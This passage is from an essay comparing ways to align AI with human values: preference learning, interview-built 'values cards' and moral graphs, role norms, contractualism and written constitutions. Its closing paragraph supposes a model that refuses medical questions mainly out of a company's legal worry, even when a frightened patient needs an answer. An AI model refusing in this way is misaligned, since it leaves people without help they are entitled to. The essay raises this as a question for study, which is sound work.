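Each row fits Nadia's Thursday choices equally well. If she truthfully said that she goes wherever Tom will enjoy himself, the learner could identify the right row and what might change her mind. For example, if Tom mentioned that he found quiet restaurants dull, the learner could revise its suggestions at once. With only her choices to learn from, it would have to wait for her to make new ones.

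A defender of preference learning could reply that the learner should wait for a choice that shows which reason a person is acting on, and often it should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept a single learned score for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost. Waiting works less well for situations that seldom arise. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that revealed preferences are reliable evidence only about choices people face, and that rare choices, such as those in emergencies, can matter a great deal morally. The argument therefore supports learning reasons only when past choices don't distinguish between them and a mistake would be serious.

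### Whether people know their reasons

Psychologists have good evidence that people often act for reasons other than those they would give, contrary to what the argument assumes. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four pairs of stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. A learner that accepted their explanations would have wrongly concluded that the pairs differed in quality and that shoppers chose on that basis.

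Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention theories that reasons mostly don't cause actions. They reply that reasons can still justify actions, and that a system meant to act on people's behalf should look for justifications. This reply works better for systems that act for people than for systems that predict their choices. If Nadia says she wants Tom to enjoy himself but actually picks restaurants to avoid headaches, her stated reason will mislead a system that predicts where she'll go. It might still be the right reason for an assistant to act on, if on reflection she'd rather have a headache than spoil his birthday. Self-reports can also help with prediction, as ratings of guilt and satisfaction did when people shared money, so the sensible response to misreporting is to test reported reasons against choices.

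### Whether a richer option description would do

Another objection is that rankings can include reasons. A designer can add features such as "loyal" or "honest" to the option description and learn how much people value each. A utility function could represent a dislike of selling friends in this way, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that the approach has considerable merit.

They doubt that thick concepts reduce to features a system can observe directly. A reader has to compare a research paper with what the field already knows to judge whether it is novel, and an observer has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do to judge whether an act is helpful. Motives that depend on the past are also hard to capture, because an ordinary reward function scores each moment separately. It can't reward someone for keeping a promise made last week unless the description of the present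 moment includes that promise.

A utility function can still represent reasons. A feature can be the output of any calculation, and Elena's utility already contained a calculation of what her colleagues would think. But somebody has to supply the calculation, and that person needs to understand the reason first. Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing what to ask people also requires this understanding. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to ask about cases such as telling a hurtful truth or keeping a promise under pressure. Nobody would pick those cases from the endless possible comparisons without already knowing what integrity is. They make the same criticism of economists who exclude choices made under the influence of addiction, since preferences alone don't determine which influences to exclude.

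The objection is right about what a utility function can express, but it also implies that the reasons have to come from somewhere other than the rankings. The choice data usually won't show whether the designer got those reasons right. *What Do People Actually Want From AI? (2026)* adds that training treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

### Building a preference out of reasons

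Even with perfect features, a utility function has to put all of a person's reasons on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a three-stage model in which a person *evaluates* the options under each concept separately, *commensurates* the results by weighing them against one another as far as she can, and then *decides*.

Suppose an employer in another city offers Nadia a better-paid job. Moving would be better for her income but worse for her friendship with Tom. In the three-stage model, the middle stage can end without a ranking because she finds no way to weigh her income against the friendship. An assistant that had learned this would explain what each choice involved and leave the decision to her.

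The model suits relational goods because it can represent a refusal to compare, which Raz thought friendship required. It is hard to test, though. Philosophers look for such gaps by improving one option slightly. If staying and moving were exactly equal, an extra 100 dollars a year should make Nadia prefer the job, so if she is as torn as before, they weren't equal. But the noisy-choice formula also predicts that such a small raise would hardly change how often people took the job. A researcher would need to offer larger raises, or ask Nadia whether she thinks the options are equal or can't compare them. A learner using the model might also mistake tiredness or politeness for a principled refusal to choose.

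### Preferences that an assistant should not satisfy

Gabriel's main objection is that even if a system has inferred someone's preferences correctly, there is no clear reason why they should decide what it does. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, because they are addicted, misinformed or too focused on the present. They also have preferences about how other people live, including whom others sleep with, and sometimes they want somebody to fail. Following Sen, Gabriel adds that preferences adapt to circumstances, so a person who has had few opportunities may want little because she has stopped hoping for more. A system that gave her what she wanted would help to keep her opportunities limited.

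One remedy is to satisfy the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This would stop Sam from eating wasabi by mistake, but a well-informed man could still want to ruin his neighbour, since, as Hume argued, knowledge and clear thinking are compatible with any goal. Another remedy is to serve people's interests, such as health, education and good relationships. Gabriel thinks people agree about these more than one might expect. But stealing can be in a person's interest too, and a list of human interests may omit the value of nature for its own sake, which Ingrid cares about.

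Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with values, by which he means beliefs about what is good and what people ought to do. Values can set limits within which an assistant follows a person's wishes. His own objection still partly applies, because values adapt to circumstances too. A woman who grew up with little may sincerely believe that it is wrong to ask for more, and an interviewer who asked about her values would record that belief. Gabriel recognizes that people's beliefs can be mistaken, and concludes that the central problem is finding a fair way to choose principles when people disagree. The alternatives to preference learning differ mainly in their methods for choosing those principles.

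### Interviewing people about their values

The most developed alternative comes from Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted something more informative than words such as "freedom", which people on opposite sides of an argument can endorse. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". If Nadia is choosing a restaurant where she can catch up with an old friend, she needs one that is open, but being open isn't something she cherishes. She may also look for one where they can talk intimately, and that criterion counts as a value.

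Their method records a value as a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when she acts on that value. Two people who say they value honesty may get different cards, because one pays attention to whether the listener could misunderstand her and has room to reply, and the other to whether her words feel true to her as she says them.

The process has four steps:

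1. A participant chooses a difficult message that somebody might send to a chatbot. In the trial there were three, from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old won't do his homework, and a user asking what weapons the rioters of January 6 carried.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asks what the reply should take into account. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan protects, or about a time when she acted on it herself, or about somebody she admires. It then drafts a card, which she can edit.
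3. GPT-4 writes short stories in which a fictional person moves from acting on one participant's card to acting on another's. Each participant reads three and judges whether the person became wiser.
4. If most of them agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second, labelled with the kind of situation it applies to. The cards and arrows together form a *moral graph*.

Here, a new value is "wiser" than an old one if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one in that situation, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else.

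Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, to find the best cards. Suppose 12 people judge that helping the girl think for herself is wiser than listing facts for her, and 7 judge that helping her find a mentor is wiser still. On direct votes, thinking for herself wins by 12 to 7. In a simple version of PageRank, each card starts with 1 point and also receives 85 percent of the score of any card it improves on. Listing facts then scores 1, thinking for herself scores 1.85 and finding a mentor scores 2.57. Finding a mentor wins because it improves on a card that was already an improvement. This assumes that these two judgments together make finding a mentor wiser than listing facts, and the researchers say that this kind of inference needs more study.

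They tried the process with 500 people chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and politics. The trial was part of a project that OpenAI funded, according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. Participants took a median of 15 minutes and together produced 85 distinct cards and 100 arrows. Ninety-seven percent completed a card, including some who began with statements such as "Abortion is murder". Afterwards, 89.1 percent felt well represented.

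The paper's abstract also reports that 89 percent of participants thought the final graph was fair. However, each participant judged only whether her own card had ended up in a fair position, shown next to one that others had judged wiser and one they had judged less wise. The result is still encouraging, since people often resent seeing their opinion outranked, but it doesn't show whether participants thought all 85 cards were placed fairly.

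Participants judged cards from other topics to be wise for their own topic 38.3 percent of the time, compared with 38.2 percent for cards from the same topic. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards apply to new situations. But the ratings would also be similar if the cards were too general to favour one reply over another, which is the fault the method was meant to avoid.

The evidence that the graph identifies expertise comes from one card. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and the most common card among them was "Informed Autonomy". As more judgments came in, this card rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

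### What the interviews would miss

This method suits identity motives best. It looks for criteria that people regard as part of living well. Yusuf could explain what being observant means to him, including that his religion permits a starving person to eat pork. A learner with that explanation wouldn't assign him a 50-point penalty for eating the sandwich in the mountains. Ingrid could explain what her valley means to her, which none of her purchases would reveal. The method captures part of what people want from friendship, such as intimacy, but a card that anybody could hold doesn't explain why Nadia wants Tom in particular.

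The chatbot would probably miss esteem as a motive. If it asked Elena what she pays attention to when she gives to the hospital, she would be more likely to mention sick children than to mention her colleagues. If she did mention her colleagues, the chatbot might discard the answer as merely instrumental. Perhaps a system shouldn't serve that motive, but one that leaves it out will wrongly predict that she gives as much in private.

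The main new distortion is therefore that people flatter themselves, and the interviewer can make this worse. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long exchange with an AI, it is hard to tell which statements a user would have made unprompted and which the AI suggested and she accepted. Their warning is about methods that store values as plain text, but it also applies to a chatbot that drafts a card for her to approve. Edelman, who also co-wrote the interview study, and his colleagues consider the cards more robust because people have to describe what they attend to in real choices. This makes slogans harder to submit, but it doesn't stop Elena from describing herself as more generous than she is.

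A researcher could check the cards by using them to predict choices. After an interview, the researcher could give Elena some decisions to make in private and others to make in front of colleagues. If her card predicted only the public ones, it would describe how she wants to appear. An easier check would compare the card with the reasons she gives for everyday decisions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap (2025)* describes a way to do this at scale, using a language model to extract the values expressed in written explanations and software to sort them into 60 groups. The groups overlapped heavily, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 1 means complete separation, so the method might miss fine differences. This check also compares one self-description with another, so it is a weaker test than predicting choices.

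Another worry is that GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Bob, who learned to love conspiracy theories, would also say that he had become wiser. The graph relies on readers' judgments rather than Bob's own, which is an advantage, but those readers have seen a persuasive account of his change. One test would be to give some readers a story in which the person changes in the opposite direction. If they found that change wise too, the arrow would reflect the storytelling.

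Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a model on their graph when they published these results, so the trial can't show whether such a model would benefit anyone. They also warn that the process may not work in countries with very different cultures, and that the best values for a human adviser may not be the best for a machine.

### Norms that fit a role

Another approach is to work out what a good assistant would do, which leaves open much of what its user privately wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already do this without describing it that way. Priya was judging which answer was better advice by the standards in her instructions, not reporting which one she would enjoy. On this view, her choices are evidence about a norm for assistants, and a developer who treats them as a measure of human preferences has misunderstood the data.

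They suggest some norms for an assistant that helps one person over a long period. It shouldn't assume that it knows her preferences, or carry them over from one setting to another without good reason. When she chooses between options that can't be compared, it should inform her and stay neutral. It should let her values change without manipulating them, and it should respect other people, for example by refusing to harm them.

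Norms of this kind could deal with relational goods in a way scores do not. Tetlock and colleagues found that people object to market prices in relationships that run on other principles. A system that applied the norms of friendship would not offer Nadia money to miss Tom's birthday, so it would not need to learn how much she would charge.

A system might learn unwritten norms from behaviour. Edelman and colleagues describe a method in which a learner looks for things that many people do and that their individual desires don't explain. If everyone claps at the end of a friend's bad play, the learner can conclude that clapping is how this audience shows appreciation, without assuming that each person enjoys clapping. This conclusion depends on an accurate model of their desires. If they all clapped because the director was watching, and the learner didn't know that, it would mistake a wish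 to please him for a norm. Researchers could check by seeing whether people still clap when the director is away, and whether they disapprove of anyone who doesn't.

### Norms that people could agree to

Somebody still has to decide which norms are good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on *contractualism*, the family of theories on which fair rules are those that the people affected would agree to. A system could estimate what each party would accept if they bargained, or predict what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

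The second test can distinguish an assistant that raises a YMCA member's standing by getting her to the gym from one that does so by embarrassing her friends. If every member had the first kind and came four extra times, nobody's standing would change, but they would all be fitter. If every member had the second kind, they would all be embarrassed and no fitter. The members would therefore have good reason to allow the first and forbid the second. Under contractualism, Tom also has a say in the advice Nadia gets, although he never sees or rates it.

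These tests answer the authority question without identifying anyone's motive. If readers would all object to a service that hid a public hearing from them, an assistant wouldn't have to know whether Ingrid reads about her valley for comfort or out of concern. This is useful when motives are hard to identify, but it also means the norms don't help the assistant work out what would please her.

People may not agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people are more likely to agree on a few rules than on a ranking of every outcome. They add that people who disagree can use different systems where a system hardly affects outsiders. As a fallback, they propose working out what people *would* agree to, but this introduces its own distortion because the system or its designer has to imagine people's answers. One check would be to show the resulting rule to the people it burdens and record how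 many reject it.

Real agreement can also be unjust. *Position (2026)*, a paper arguing that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. In the town where people think of nursing as women's work, most residents might happily agree that an AI system should discourage Marco from applying. The paper proposes minimum requirements that no agreement may override. Contractualists could answer that Marco has reasonable grounds to reject the rule, so it was never fair. Both answers would protect him, but each depends on a judgment about fairness that doesn't come from the residents' agreement.

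### Written constitutions

Developers can also write down how they want a system to behave. In *constitutional AI*, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and the developers train it on the revisions. A model also compares pairs of answers using the same principles, which replaces many comparisons that human raters would otherwise make.

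Early lists of principles were vague. *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, 2024) criticised a principle in Claude's constitution that favoured the answer that most encouraged "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". People disagree about what freedom is, and the principle didn't specify when it applied or what to do if freedom and brotherhood conflicted.

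This complaint applies less to the documents of 2026, because they include reasons, which a ranking of answers does not. In January of that year Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that consists mostly of explanations, with a short list of things the model must never do. Under it, Claude should consider a person's long-term wellbeing as well as her immediate request, and avoid flattering her or encouraging a dependence that she wouldn't endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them and includes examples of better and worse answers.

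Edelman and colleagues' deeper objection to what they call *values-as-text* is that the text can't guarantee how a model will interpret it, or that the model will interpret it the same way next time. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model told to be helpful could supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. When a model gives harmful advice, its developers can't easily tell whether it misunderstood "helpful", "safe" or how the two fit together. Adding explanations to the text narrows the possible interpretations but doesn't make it any easier to verify how the model uses those explanations. Values cards have some of the same weakness, since a language model has to interpret them too, but their fixed format makes it easier to check whether an answer reflects the right considerations.

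A constitution can cover all four motives. It can include instructions not to flatter people who want esteem, to support their friendships, to respect their religious commitments and to leave them their daydreams. But the model still has to learn which of these matters to a particular user from her words and choices. Researchers could test this with pairs of requests that differ only in the user's reason. Yusuf might ask for a recipe without pork because of his faith, and another user because he dislikes the taste. If each then asked whether gelatin was all right, the model should warn Yusuf that it often comes from pigs, and could tell the other user that he won't taste it. Researchers could also ask people who had read the constitution, but not the model's answers, to predict those answers. The accuracy of their predictions would show how far the text alone determines the model's answers.

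A constitution reflects its writers' values, and a company that publishes one is also describing itself to customers and regulators. Like Elena when she explains why she gives to the hospital, the company is tempted to give a flattering reason. A developer might write that a model declines medical questions out of concern for patients, when the company's main worry is lawsuits. Both reasons lead to the same refusal in most conversations, but they differ when a frightened patient needs an answer that carries some legal risk. An outsider could use those conversations to find out which reason the model had learned.
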